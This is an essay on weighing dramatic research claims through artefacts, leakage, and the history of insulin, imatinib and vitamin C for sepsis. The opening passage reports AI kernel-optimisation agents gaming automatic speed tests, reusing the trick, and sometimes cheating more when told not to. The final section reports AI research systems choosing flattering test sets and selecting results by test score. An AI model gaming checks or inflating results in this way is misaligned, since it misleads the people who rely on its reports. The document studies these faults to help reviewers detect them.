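Staying below a physical limit is much weaker evidence that a result is real than exceeding the limit is that it is wrong. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes a study in which AI agents made 40 attempts at each of 59 KernelBench tasks. An automatic detector flagged any program that ran more than 10% faster than the hardware limit. It flagged few programs, because most of the false gains were too small to exceed that limit. A second check, in which a language model read the code alongside an estimate of the work it should require, caught far more. For one set-up using GPT-5.2, filtering reduced the average speed-up from 5.34 times to 2.85 times.

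In the same study, once an agent had produced a program that cheated the test, its later attempts tended to reuse the trick, so ten fast programs in a row could all depend on one fault. Stronger models also cheated more often. In the GPT-5.2 set-up with the most inflated speed-up, the checks excluded 306 of 2,360 attempts (13%), though some of those had merely called existing library functions instead of writing new code. A 5% prior for an artefact may therefore be too low for AI agents that work toward an automatic score.

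When the researchers told a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, not to game the test, flagged attempts fell in some set-ups but rose from 50 to 95 in another.

### Answers hidden in the data

An artefact can also come from a model's training data. In 2020, a team led from the University of California San Diego reported in *Nature* that different types of tumour carry different microbes. The researchers searched DNA sequences from thousands of cancer patients for traces of bacteria and viruses, and trained models to recognise 33 types of cancer from those traces. Many of the models were almost perfect, which raised hopes of diagnosing cancer from a blood sample.

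The accuracy looked too good. Tumours contain very little microbial DNA, laboratories contaminate samples easily, and the samples came from many hospitals. Some of the microbes that the models relied on were not known to live in people.

In 2023 Abraham Gihawi, Steven Salzberg and colleagues reanalyzed the raw sequences and found that most of the DNA classified as bacterial was human, partly because the reference collection of bacterial genomes contained human sequences. A step meant to remove differences between laboratories had also given each cancer type an artificial signature, even for microbes that had not appeared in the samples. The models had learned to tell cancers apart by these signatures. *Nature* retracted the paper in 2024. The original team has argued that a real signal survives in corrected analyses, which is possible, but the near-perfect figures are no longer evidence for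 it.

The second fault is a form of data leakage, of which duplication is a simpler example. If a model is right about 70% of new cases, but 30% of the test cases are copies of training cases that it always gets right, its measured accuracy will be 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 79%. If the answer itself leaks into the data, as it did with the cancer signatures, accuracy can approach 100% however hard the problem is. A near-perfect score on a hard problem is therefore about what a leak would produce, and a model tested without leakage would seldom achieve it.

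Leakage can also produce less spectacular results. Kapoor and Narayanan, who compiled the list of some 650 affected papers, looked closely at research on predicting civil wars. Several papers had reported that complex machine-learning models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in each of those papers. For instance, one team had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in any way that mattered. They had to rerun the code to discover this, because the errors weren't visible in the papers.

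A referee who has only the text of a paper can't rule out leakage, but can estimate how likely it is by comparing the model with simple methods and with the people who supplied the correct answers. If a complex model greatly outperforms simple methods on a problem where people have made slow progress for decades, leakage is a serious possibility. If two pathologists agree on 90% of slides, and a model matches one pathologist's labels on 99%, the model may be picking up something other than the disease, such as the hospital's scanner.

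### Data that nobody could vouch for

In late 2024, an MIT doctoral student in economics released a paper about a large, unnamed American company that gave an AI tool to more than 1,000 of its materials scientists. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Two prominent MIT economists praised the work, and newspapers covered it.

The study itself looked too good, because economists seldom get a dataset like the one it described. The company had apparently introduced the tool to its teams in random order, kept detailed records of how the scientists spent their time, and shared all this with one student. The 44% gain, by contrast, is not a very large effect by any definition used in medicine, and applying Twyman's law would hardly have raised doubts about it.

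The first known challenge came in January 2025, when a computer scientist with experience in materials research asked the two economists how the tool worked and how a laboratory he had never heard of could have made such gains. They could not resolve his questions and took them to MIT. In May 2025 the university announced that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the public server where the student had posted it. MIT cited student privacy and did not publish its findings, so outsiders do not know exactly what was wrong.

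The useful questions in this case were where the data came from and who else had seen them. The size of the effect gave no clue to whether the result was an error, and no statistical test of the published tables could have settled it. When a claim rests on private data, a reviewer should treat an artefact as more likely until someone independent has confirmed that the data exist.

The disavowal also does not show that AI tools fail to help materials scientists. If the data are worthless, the paper is not evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is 1), and readers it made more optimistic should return to their earlier view.

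## Insulin, imatinib and other dramatic effects that held

Some very large effects are real. Insulin, first used successfully in 1922, and imatinib, a leukaemia drug first given to patients in 1998, did roughly as much good as the first successful reports suggested. A reviewer can learn from what people knew about these drugs at the time, and from treatments that looked just as dramatic but later failed.

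### Diabetes before insulin

In type 1 diabetes, the pancreas stops making insulin, a hormone that lets the body use sugar. Sugar builds up in the blood and spills into the urine, and the body burns fat instead, producing acids called ketones that eventually cause coma and death. Patients did not recover on their own. The James Lind Library's *The introduction of successful treatment of diabetes mellitus with insulin* puts the life expectancy of young patients before the First World War at 1.3 years from diagnosis. Allan's *Diabetes Before and After Insulin* recounts that in 1898 two Boston doctors reviewed 74 years of records at Massachusetts General Hospital and concluded that mortality had not materially changed over that period.

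From about 1915, the American specialists Frederick Allen and Elliott Joslin put diabetes patients on near-starvation diets, and life expectancy for the young rose to 2.9 years. The evidence that the diets caused the rise was poor. According to Mazur (2011), in *Why were "starvation diets" promoted for diabetes in the pre-insulin period?*, Joslin, the leading specialist of the day, found that 16.9% of his fatal cases up to 1915 had died in the first year of the disease, against 14.8% of those up to 1916, and called his tables "irrefutable evidence" of progress. But the difference was small, and 408 of the 500 patients in the second group were also in the first.

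Researchers had known since about 1890 that removing a dog's pancreas causes diabetes, so pancreatic extract was an obvious treatment to try. De Leiva-Hidalgo and de Leiva-Pérez (2022), in *On the occasion of the centennial of insulin therapy (1922–2022)*, describe how the Berlin doctor Georg Zuelzer gave one to eight patients between 1906 and 1908. A six-year-old boy's ketones disappeared after an injection, but he also ran a fever and vomited. When the extract ran out, he got worse within two or three days, and he died soon after leaving hospital. In 1909 another doctor, J. Forschbach, confirmed that the extract reduced sugar in the urine, but he stopped because two of his patients had high fevers and other toxic effects. The company paying for the work withdrew.

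Forschbach had good reason not to inject more people with that extract. But the fever came at least partly from impurities, and the fall in sugar was real. By 1914 Zuelzer had a purer extract, which gave many of his dogs convulsions because it lowered their blood sugar too far. The convulsions were a sign of how well the extract worked. The war interrupted his research that year, and his new sponsor cancelled the project, worried about the war and the danger of low blood sugar. Doctors did not have a usable extract for another eight years.

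### Leonard Thompson's two extracts

In December 1921 Frederick Banting, a young Canadian surgeon, told a meeting at Yale that he and the student Charles Best had made an extract that always lowered the blood sugar of diabetic dogs. The University of Toronto's *VI. From Embarrassment to Triumph* notes that their notebooks did not support the word "always". Earlier extracts had caused fever, yet the two men had recorded the temperature of only one dog, and it had a high fever. The specialists in the audience were friendly but unconvinced, which was reasonable given what they had heard.

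The first human tests were no better. The University of Toronto's *First Clinical Trials* reports that a diabetic friend of Banting's swallowed some extract on 21 December, with no benefit. On 11 January 1922, a doctor at Toronto General Hospital injected Banting and Best's extract into Leonard Thompson, a 14-year-old who weighed 65 pounds and was close to death. The extract did little and caused an abscess, so the hospital stopped the treatment after that day. On 23 January, Thompson received a purer extract from the biochemist James Collip, who had found that the active substance separates out when the alcohol in the mixture exceeds about 90%.

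| Injection | Blood sugar (mg per 100 ml) | Sugar in the urine | Ketones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January, Banting and Best's extract | 440 before, 320 after | 91.5 g a day before, 84 g after | Strongly positive before and after |
| 23 January, Collip's extract | 520 before, 120 after | Almost disappeared | Disappeared |

The January 11 figures show how easily a weak result can be made to look better. The total sugar in Thompson's urine fell by only 8%. Its concentration fell more, by 18%, because he also passed more urine, and his blood sugar fell by 27%. Someone who wanted a success could have reported the blood sugar alone. In his Nobel lecture, *Diabetes and Insulin*, Banting (1925) said that the early extract had made patients' urine sugar-free and that the problem was abscesses. Thompson's hospital record doesn't support this account in his case.

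The second result was clear without such help, because the boy's blood sugar fell to 120, which is about normal, in a day. He received the extract almost daily until 4 February and became visibly stronger. The group treated six more patients that month, and its March paper reported that all seven had improved.

A reviewer who followed these events could have updated the probability that the Toronto group's extract could control diabetes in people. The likelihood ratios below are rough judgements.

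| Date | New evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1921 | Promising but uneven results in dogs | – | 15% |
| 11 January 1922 | Small fall in sugar, abscess | 0.6 | 10% |
| 23–24 January | Normal blood sugar within a day, no ketones | 50 | 84% |
| March | Six more patients, all improved | 20 | 99% |

The failure on 11 January should have lowered belief only a little, since a crude first extract might well be weak even if the idea was right. The ratio of 50 comes from assuming that a working extract had an even chance of producing such a response and a useless one about a 1 in 100 chance, for example through a mixed-up blood sample. The ratio of 20 is deliberately low. If each of the six patients independently had a 5% chance of improving anyway, all six would improve about once in 64 million times. But the same hospital treated and measured them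 all, so one mistake could have affected every case.

Other teams could rule that out. In July 1922 John Murlin, who had worked on pancreatic extracts for years, injected one into a patient in Rochester, New York, whose blood sugar fell from 513 to 241. Endorsements were weaker evidence. *Editorial Notes* (1922), published that September in a Bristol medical journal, called the extract "a therapeutic measure of unquestionable value". It cites the Toronto group's March paper, which had used exactly those words, so the journal was repeating the group's opinion of its own work.

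The editorial also suggested that insulin might be a true cure, which went too far. *On the Diagnosis and Treatment of Diabetes Mellitus*, an early article on using insulin, warned against assuming that a diabetic with insulin is a normal person. Thompson lived for another 13 years, then died at 27 of pneumonia and complications of his diabetes, according to the University of Toronto's *Leonard Thompson*. The immediate effect also varied. When Banting gave five patients the same dose, the smallest fall in blood sugar was 12 mg per 100 ml, while some falls exceeded 120. A reviewer in 1922 could have been almost certain that insulin worked while knowing little about how long it would keep people alive.

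### A leukaemia with one cause

In chronic myeloid leukaemia, the bone marrow makes too many white blood cells. The chronic phase usually lasted a few years, followed by a blast crisis, in which immature cells took over and patients died within months. Nearly all patients have the Philadelphia chromosome, an abnormality that researchers first saw in 1960. It forms when two chromosomes swap pieces, joining two genes into one called BCR-ABL. The fused gene makes an enzyme that constantly signals the cell to divide.

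By the time of the first trial, there was good evidence that this gene caused the disease. In 1990 researchers put it into the bone marrow of mice, and the mice developed a similar leukaemia. In 1996 the oncologist Brian Druker and colleagues reported that a compound later named imatinib, which blocks the enzyme, cut the growth of leukaemia colonies from patients' cells by 92% to 98% without inhibiting normal colonies. Most cancer drugs that kill cells in a dish fail in people, so a reviewer in 1998 might have given imatinib perhaps a one in five chance of working, several times the usual rate.

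Druker's team published the dose-finding trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in April 2001. It included 83 patients in the chronic phase for whom interferon had failed. Successive groups received higher doses, from 25 to 1,000 mg a day. Few patients on the lowest doses had a complete response, meaning normal blood counts, but 53 of the 54 who received 300 mg or more did, usually within four weeks.

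Normal blood counts alone would have been weak evidence for imatinib, because older chemotherapy could also produce them in many patients while leaving the abnormal cells in the marrow. Counting those cells gave stronger evidence. Of the 54 patients, 17 (31%) had a major response, meaning that at most 35% of the dividing cells examined had the Philadelphia chromosome, and in 7 of the 17 it was undetectable. Interferon, the only widely used drug that sometimes produced such responses, had already failed in these patients.

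A companion paper tested the drug in advanced disease.

| Patients in the 2001 papers | Number | Any blood response | Complete blood response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic phase, at least 300 mg a day | 54 | – | 53 (98%) |
| Myeloid blast crisis | 38 | 21 (55%) | 4 (11%) |
| Lymphoid blast crisis or a related acute leukaemia | 20 | 14 (70%) | 4 (20%) |

The responses in advanced disease were also short-lived. All but one of the patients in the last row had relapsed or stopped responding by the time of publication, and only seven of the 38 patients in the second row were still in remission on treatment. Applying the 98% figure to patients with advanced disease would have been a mistake, even though the drug and the fused gene were the same.

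The relapses nevertheless strengthened the case that imatinib worked by blocking the enzyme, because the disease returned when the drug could no longer block it. Later in 2001, another team examined patients who had relapsed and found the enzyme active again in all of them. In six of nine, a single change in the enzyme had made it resistant to the drug.

In April 2001, a reviewer should have been nearly certain that imatinib acted on the disease, but much less certain that it lengthened lives, because the median follow-up was under a year. American regulators approved the drug in May, before results from any randomised trial were available. The IRIS trial randomly assigned 1,106 newly diagnosed patients to imatinib or to interferon with a chemotherapy drug. After 18 months, an estimated 76.2% of the imatinib group had no detectable Philadelphia chromosome, compared with 14.5% of the other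 group. The relative risk was 5.3 and the odds ratio was 19, in a trial far larger than most trials with very large reported effects.

The response rate had risen since the first trial in 2001, when only 7 of 54 patients (13%) lost all detectable sign of the chromosome. The patients in that trial had been ill for longer and had received the drug for less time than those in the later one. Effects usually decline on retesting, but they can grow if the first test was on the hardest cases.

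IRIS showed less about survival than its size suggests. After ten years, an estimated 83.3% of the imatinib group were alive, compared with 78.8% of the group that started on interferon. But two-thirds of the interferon group had switched to imatinib, most of them early, so the small gap understates the benefit. In pooled trials from before imatinib, 57% of patients on interferon were alive after only five years. Other care also improved between those trials and IRIS, but few of those improvements would have helped so much in this disease.

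### A signal that stands out from the noise

Nobody ran a randomised trial of insulin against no insulin in dying children. In *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007) tried to say when such a trial can be skipped. They treat the expected course without treatment as noise and the change after treatment as signal. If a condition is stable or steadily worsening and suddenly improves after treatment, little else could explain the change.

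Their simplest example is a child with a bead stuck in one nostril. The mother closes the other nostril and blows into the child's mouth, and the bead comes out within ten seconds. It had been stuck for perhaps two hours, which is 720 periods of ten seconds. They compare the two rates, counting half a success in the untreated time to avoid dividing by zero:

rate ratio = (1/1) / (0.5/720) = 1,440

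A port-wine stain, a type of birthmark, is a slower example. If it hasn't changed for 10 years and fades within three months of laser treatment, the ratio is (1/3)/(0.5/120) = 80.

The same calculation for Leonard Thompson depends on how many days count as the baseline. He had been diabetic for about two years, or 730 days, and his blood sugar became normal within one day of the second extract, which gives a ratio of (1/1)/(0.5/730) = 1,460. But nobody had tested his blood on most of those days. A cautious reviewer might count only the 12 days since the first extract, which gives a ratio of 24. Glasziou and colleagues also want the probability of a coincidence to be below 0.01. With the 12-day baseline, the probability of an improvement falling by luck on the last of 13 days is 1 in 13, so Thompson alone would fail this test, but the seven patients together would pass it easily.

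Glasziou and colleagues suggest that a rate ratio above 10, together with a p-value below 0.01, very probably reflects a real effect. They chose 10 because simulations had suggested that confounding (a difference between the treated and untreated patients other than the treatment) rarely explains relative risks beyond 5 to 10. A formula that the statisticians Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding published in 2017 shows why. To explain away a relative risk RR completely, an unmeasured confounder must be linked to both the treatment and the outcome by a relative risk of at least

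RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

To fully explain away a relative risk of 2, a confounder equally associated with the treatment and the outcome would need a risk ratio of at least 3.4 with each. A difference in wealth or health between two groups can sometimes be that strong. For a relative risk of 10, the confounder would need a risk ratio of at least 19.5 with each, which would be hard to overlook. Observational studies wrongly credited hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene with large health benefits, but the relative risks were only about 2 (or 0.5).

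The threshold is a rule of thumb, as Glasziou and colleagues say, and its ratio grows if someone picks a longer untreated period or a shorter treated one. People also report successes more readily than failures. Glasziou and colleagues found only one series of patients for the blowing technique, and it worked in 15 of 19 children. That is good enough to recommend the technique, but lower than a parent might expect from a ratio of 1,440. A dramatic effect in one condition also may not extend to others. The sulphonamides, the first widely used antibacterial drugs, had dramatic effects on some severe infections, but doctors needed controlled trials to tell whether the drugs helped with milder ones.

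Most guideline panels use a more formal system called GRADE to rate certainty in a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high, and observational studies have traditionally started at low. A panel can raise the rating of observational evidence by one level if the relative risk is above 2 (or below 0.5) and by two levels if it is above 5 (or below 0.2), as long as the studies have no serious faults and no plausible confounder explains the result. It can also raise the rating if higher doses have larger effects. Under GRADE guidance, panels should also consider how quickly patients responded and how they were doing beforehand.

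Insulin's effect on deaths is a useful test of both rules. *Mortality in Type 1 Diabetes*, by Secrest, Washington and Orchard, gives death rates for children under 10 at Joslin's clinic of 386 per 1,000 patient-years in 1914–1922 and 61 in 1922–1926. That relative risk of 0.16 is enough for GRADE's two-level increase, but the ratio is only 6.3, so on death rates alone one of the most famous successes in medicine would miss the stricter threshold of 10. The case for insulin rested on how quickly patients recovered, which a reviewer who looks only at the final outcome may miss.

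Neither rule excludes artefacts. The false speed-ups in Sakana AI's tests were also immediate and very large, on a stable background. In Thompson's case, however, several separate signs agreed. A faulty blood-sugar test could not have removed the ketones from his urine or made him strong enough to leave his bed.

### Vitamin C for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail. In 2017 Paul Marik and colleagues, at a hospital in Norfolk, Virginia, reported in the journal *Chest* that they had treated 47 patients with vitamin C, the steroid hydrocortisone and thiamine (vitamin B1). Four of them (8.5%) died in hospital, compared with 19 (40.4%) of 47 similar patients from the preceding seven months. The treated patients also came off the drugs supporting their blood pressure after an average of 18 hours, compared with 55 hours for the earlier group.

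The relative risk of death was 0.21, nearly as low as insulin's at Joslin's clinic. The odds ratio was 0.14, with a z-value of −3.3 and a p-value just under 0.001. In the Oxford surgeons' comparison of early and later trials, the later trials usually confirmed very large effects with p-values that low, but those early trials were randomised, unlike this study.

Several large or medium-sized randomised trials followed. The first three in this table tested the combination, and LOVIT tested vitamin C alone.

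| Trial | Patients | Deaths with vitamin C | Deaths without it | Measured after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITAMINS (2020) | 211 | 28.6% | 24.5% | 90 days |
| ACTS (2020) | 200 | 34.7% | 29.3% | 30 days |
| VICTAS (2021) | 501 | 22% | 24% | 30 days |
| LOVIT (2022) | 872 | 35.4% | 31.6% | 28 days |

These differences in deaths could all be due to chance. In LOVIT, the combined rate of death or lasting organ failure was higher with vitamin C, 44.5% against 38.5%, which suggests possible harm. A smaller trial in patients who also had severe lung injury, published in 2019, found fewer deaths with vitamin C, but deaths were one of dozens of secondary outcomes, and the main outcomes showed no benefit. Supporters of the treatment objected that the trials had started it too late. Delay could weaken a real effect, but if the treatment cut deaths fivefold, four trials should still have shown some reduction.

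A reviewer in 2017 could have seen several warning signs. Some patients with sepsis recover within days and others die, depending on the infection, their general health and how early treatment begins. Any of these could have changed from one half-year to the next. Hydrocortisone on its own helps patients come off blood-pressure drugs sooner, and not all of the earlier patients had received it. When the VITAMINS trial gave hydrocortisone to both groups, they spent almost the same time alive and off those drugs.

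The estimate was also less certain than it looked. By VanderWeele and Ding's formula, a confounder would need relative risks of 9.0 to explain the whole effect, which seems implausibly strong. But with only 23 deaths, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two death rates runs from 1.75 to about 13. A confounder with relative risks of only 2.9 would be enough to bring the lower end to no effect. A moderate confounder and some luck could therefore have produced the result together.

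Shrinking the estimate would have led to the same conclusion. The prior spread of 0.21 that follows from Peto and colleagues' advice about deaths in cancer trials keeps only 11% of the log odds ratio, which moves the estimated odds ratio from 0.14 to 0.81. Even 0.81 is too optimistic, because the calculation allows for luck but not for differences between the two groups. Vitamin C is cheap and sepsis kills millions of people a year, so even a small chance of a large benefit justified a trial. But some hospitals adopted the treatment with more confidence than the result warranted.

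### When size did not separate true from false

Ioannidis (2006), in *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, describes a field in which effect size did not indicate which treatments would succeed. Before potent HIV drugs arrived, 25 randomised trials had reported treatments that significantly improved patients' survival. Some of these treatments were later approved, some remained controversial, and later trials contradicted others, but effect sizes were similar across all three groups. Ioannidis does not find the apparent survival benefits of several of these treatments credible, including those of interferon and an immune stimulant called immuthiol.

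For that set of treatments, a larger effect had a likelihood ratio of about 1. This suggests that, among ordinary positive trials, a reviewer gains little by preferring the one with the biggest benefit. Size could still matter for effects like insulin's. The comparison includes none of these, because it covers a period before any HIV treatment worked very well.

Extreme p-values and many repetitions can mislead as well. In 1994 *Nature* featured on its cover a gene reported to explain 75% of the inherited variation in bone density. Three years later the team admitted a laboratory error, but a weaker association remained. More than 100 studies, mostly small, tried to reproduce it. One analysis of them produced a p-value of 9 × 10⁻¹⁶, using a method that Ioannidis calls questionable. Then a collaboration tested about 100 times as many people as the original study. Its main odds ratios were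 all between 0.98 and 1.02, and the gene explained less than 1% of the variation.

### Features worth looking for

Comparing these cases suggests which features of a dramatic claim should change a reviewer's confidence in it. The likelihood ratios in the table compare a real large effect with a modest or absent one. They are judgements based on a handful of cases, and another reviewer could reasonably halve or double them.

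| Feature | Insulin | Imatinib | Vitamin C for sepsis | Rough likelihood ratio if present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition stable or worsening, and a response far faster than any natural change | Yes | Yes | No, sepsis can improve quickly by itself | 20 |
| Separate team obtains it with its own materials and patients | Yes | Yes | No | 10 |
| Effect disappears when the treatment stops or can no longer act | Yes | Yes | Not tested | 5 |
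| Treatment acts on a demonstrated cause of the disease | Yes | Yes | No, the mechanism was only plausible | 5 |
| Higher dose or purer product works better | Yes | Yes | Not tested | 3 |
| Nearly every patient responds | 7 of 7 | 53 of 54 | Hard to tell, as most untreated patients also survived | 3 |
| p-value below 0.001, without randomisation | – | – | Yes | 2 |
| Larger effect than other positive results in the field | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 to 2 |

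A reviewer shouldn't multiply all the values in the column, because some of the features largely repeat the same evidence. If a condition never improves by itself and a treatment works quickly, nearly every patient will respond and the effect will probably fade when treatment stops. It is safer to count only the strongest of these features, then include the evidence about the cause and the separate team's result. If a claim has prior odds of 1 to 100, a fast response on a stable background raises them to 1 to 5, a probability of 17%. The same result from a separate team then raises the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%.

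The separate team's result is especially important when the main worry is an artefact. A faulty instrument can make an effect look fast, universal and dose-dependent, but it can't affect the results of a laboratory that doesn't use it.

The absence of one of these features is often weaker evidence than its presence. Zuelzer's extract had serious side effects and Thompson's first injection barely worked, but neither result showed that the idea of treating diabetes with pancreatic extract was wrong. The absence mattered more for vitamin C in sepsis, because the main reason for trusting a comparison without randomisation is that the disease has a stable course, and sepsis does not.

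### The bias of famous cases

Insulin and imatinib are famous because they succeeded. Glasziou and colleagues asked for examples of treatments that doctors had accepted without randomised trials, and listed 16, from insulin to stitching large wounds. They did not ask for treatments that had looked equally dramatic and then failed, so the examples can't show how often treatments that look this dramatic turn out not to work.

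Some dramatic effects did not hold. In the 1950s surgeons tied off arteries in the chest to relieve angina, the pain caused by too little blood reaching the heart, and many patients reported striking improvement. In two small trials, published in 1959 and 1960, surgeons gave some patients only a cut in the skin, and those patients improved about as much as the ones whose arteries were tied. Angina comes and goes, and the main measure was patients' own reports, so applying the criterion of a stable background would have raised doubts. But a reviewer who learned about dramatic effects from a list of successes would not come across this operation.

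Studying only the dramatic claims that proved true can show which features they share, but not how often false claims have the same features. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 1,000 dramatic claims are true, and that 90% of the true ones, or 18, involve a fast response on a stable background. If 2% of the 980 false claims also appear to have this feature, that adds about 20 claims, and a claim with the feature is true slightly less than half the time. If 10% of the false claims appear to have it, that adds 98, and the figure drops to 16%.

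Ioannidis reports a study in which researchers started instead with 101 papers, published between 1979 and 1983 in six leading basic science journals, that clearly promised a major new treatment or means of prevention. By 2003, randomised trials had tested 27 of the promised technologies, and 19 had at least one positive trial. Five were licensed for use, and one was widely used.

That makes 5% in licensed use after about twenty years, but the other 95% of claims were not necessarily false. Nobody had published a randomised trial of 74 of the technologies, and a discovery can be true without leading to a practical treatment. Money also affected which technologies people tested, as papers with authors from industry were about ten times as likely to lead to experiments in humans.

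The record of very large effects in Cochrane's database includes failures but omits treatments as obviously effective as insulin for dying children, so very large survival benefits are somewhat less rare than it implies. A reviewer who relied on that record alone would have been too sceptical of insulin in 1922. Using only the list of 16 would have made a reviewer too hopeful about vitamin C in 2017.

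A fair count of how often dramatic claims hold up would include every claim that met a fixed definition of "dramatic" when it was published. Someone would record the features in the table before learning how each claim turned out, then follow all the claims for the same number of years, including those that people quietly dropped. They would keep untested claims separate from refuted ones, and record whether each effect appeared on retesting and how large it was. No such count appears to exist for AI-driven discovery, but starting one would require little more than a dated public list and someone to maintain it.

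## Choosing the checks and wording the verdict

On the figures used so far, the reported 50-fold gain in yield has a 17% chance of being a real large effect and an 83% chance of being an artefact. Studying the same report more closely won't change these figures much. A further check can change them more, but only if a real effect and an artefact would tend to give different results.

### What a pass is worth

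The most obvious check is to run the procedure again, but a fault in the instrument or the analysis code will usually affect the repeat too. If 95% of real effects and 95% of artefacts pass a repeat on the same pipeline, a pass leaves the probability that the effect is real unchanged at 17%.

An independent check does not share the equipment, data, code or people that could have produced the artefact. Suppose that 90% of real effects pass it, but only 5% of artefacts. The odds of a real effect against an artefact start at 1 to 5, and the result of the check changes them as follows:

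odds after a pass = (1/5) × (0.90/0.05) = 3.6, a probability of 78%

odds after a failure = (1/5) × (0.10/0.95) = 0.021, a probability of 2%

Such a check need not take long. Suppose the laboratory measures yield by how brightly the product glows, and a new additive also glows. The false gain will appear in every repeat, grow with the dose of additive, and disappear without it, just as a real gain would. But weighing the purified product would reveal the mistake in an afternoon.

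The next table ranks the checks people usually request for the 50-fold claim. The pass rates are rough judgements. A negative control is a run in which a real effect should not appear, such as one with no starting material. The claim passes this check if no gain appears.

| Check | Real effects that pass | Artefacts that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
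|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun on the same pipeline | 95% | 95% | 1.0 | 17% | 17% |
| Blinded measurement | 95% | 90% | 1.1 | 17% | 9% |
| Untouched data from the same instrument | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 19% | 5% |
| Dose response | 95% | 75% | 1.3 | 20% | 4% |
| Removal of the supposed cause | 90% | 40% | 2.3 | 31% | 3% |
| Negative control | 95% | 30% | 3.2 | 39% | 1% |
| Another laboratory with its own equipment, materials and code | 90% | 5% | 18 | 78% | 2% |

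Several checks add little support if the claim passes but count heavily against it if it fails. On these figures, the claim has about a 59% chance of failing the negative control, which takes only one extra run, and a failure would be nearly enough to reject it. It therefore makes sense to start with inexpensive checks that could refute the claim, and to pay for another laboratory only if it passes them.

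As with the features of dramatic discoveries, a reviewer shouldn't multiply overlapping ratios. The ranking of checks also depends on the field. For a model that predicts disease, where leakage is often the main worry, a test on untouched data from a different hospital might belong near the top.

### Evidence on the usual requests

*Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 96 AI-written research reports together with their code and found a serious mismatch in 28, such as leaked test data or an algorithm different from the one described. The reported numbers reproduced in 8 of those 28 cases (29%) and in 25 of the other 68 (37%), so a successful rerun is only weak evidence that a report has no serious mismatch (likelihood ratio 1.3). The team's auditing software caught seven of the eight mismatched reports whose numbers reproduced by comparing the code with the report.

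*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) audited 75 AI-written papers and found that one system's scores reproduced in 11 of 12 papers, although its described method matched its code in only 5 of 15. Reruns did reveal that in four papers from another system, the reported score came from a different version of the program than the one submitted.

A dose response can add little evidence, as one drug screen shows. In *Identifying SARS-CoV-2 antiviral compounds by screening for small molecule inhibitors*, Zeng, Weissmann and colleagues (2021) tested more than 5,000 compounds for ones that block a coronavirus enzyme. They retested 33 promising compounds at a range of doses, and 27 inhibited the enzyme at reasonably low concentrations. But some compounds form clumps that disable almost any enzyme, so the team repeated the test with a little detergent, which breaks up clumps. Only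 5 of the 27 kept their strength, so the dose-response test had raised the share of good candidates only from 5 in 33 (15%) to 5 in 27 (19%).

The team had also changed other conditions in the detergent test. When it retested 15 compounds with detergent as the only change, 13 became more than four times weaker. A small test for one likely fault was far more useful here than a general request for more data.

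Removing the supposed cause of an effect can show that the explanation is wrong even if the effect is real. Cancer researchers had used RNA interference to suppress a gene called MELK and concluded that tumour cells needed it to grow. *CRISPR/Cas9 mutagenesis invalidates a putative cancer dependency targeted in on-going clinical trials* reports that cells in all 13 cancer lines tested could grow after researchers disabled the gene itself. A drug designed to block MELK does stop cells dividing, but by acting on something else. The paper also cites a search for genes involved in cell division in which the top 34 hits seemed to support one another, but all had the same unintended effect on one other gene.

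Blinding keeps the people who measure an outcome from knowing which samples received the treatment. *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* (Holman, Head and colleagues, 2015) compared 83 pairs of similar experiments and found effects about 27% larger without blinding. Earlier comparisons in clinical trials had put the figure between 22% and 68%. But *The Need for Randomization in Animal Trials* found no overall difference across 7,140 comparisons. Blinding is worth requesting when people score behaviour by eye and the claimed effect is modest, but a bias of this size could not make a treatment with no effect appear to produce a 50-fold gain.

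Another laboratory's result is a much weaker check if it borrows the original analysis code or asks the same AI model to write a new version. In *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) recommend fixing the wording of the claim before any tool runs, and making each tool work from that wording instead of translating another tool's code. Someone should then describe in plain words what each program actually tested and compare that description with the claim.

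A reviewer also needs to know an AI system's error rate before putting its verdict on this scale. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) describes agents that judged whether investment returns were predictable. Their false-positive rates were high and differed between models. Telling the agents which significance level to use reduced false positives, but they also detected fewer real signals. A reviewer can test the checker on some claims known to be true and some known to be false, then calculate the ratio.

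A real effect can also fail a check, which is why the table never gives real effects a pass rate of 100%. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) reports that the organisers of a project to reproduce ICML conference papers withdrew an accusation of error because their reproduction had compared running times in different units. In one of Shen and colleagues' cases, the reproduction gave a lower score than the report because a file needed for the full experiment was unusable. They recorded that check as blocked rather than failed, which is the right way to record a test that could not be run.

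### What logs and code reveal

The paper an AI system writes may be the least informative thing a reviewer can examine. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning research from idea to finished paper. They looked for four faults, using an invented puzzle that the systems could not have seen in training.

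| Fault | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing test sets that flatter the method | Chose the first four on the list in 82% of selections | 47% of choices came from the easiest group when it saw earlier best scores, 18% when it did not |
| Data leakage | No use of test data in training | No use of test data in training |
| Misuse of performance measures | No sign of deliberate misuse, but the choice depended on the order in the instructions | No sign of deliberate misuse, but it often substituted other measures |
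| Selecting results by their test scores | Chose the worst-trained candidate 10% of the time, up from 1% | Chose it 49% of the time, up from 0% |

For the last row, the researchers gave each system five candidate experiments and swapped the test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training results had the best test score. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices as before the swap.

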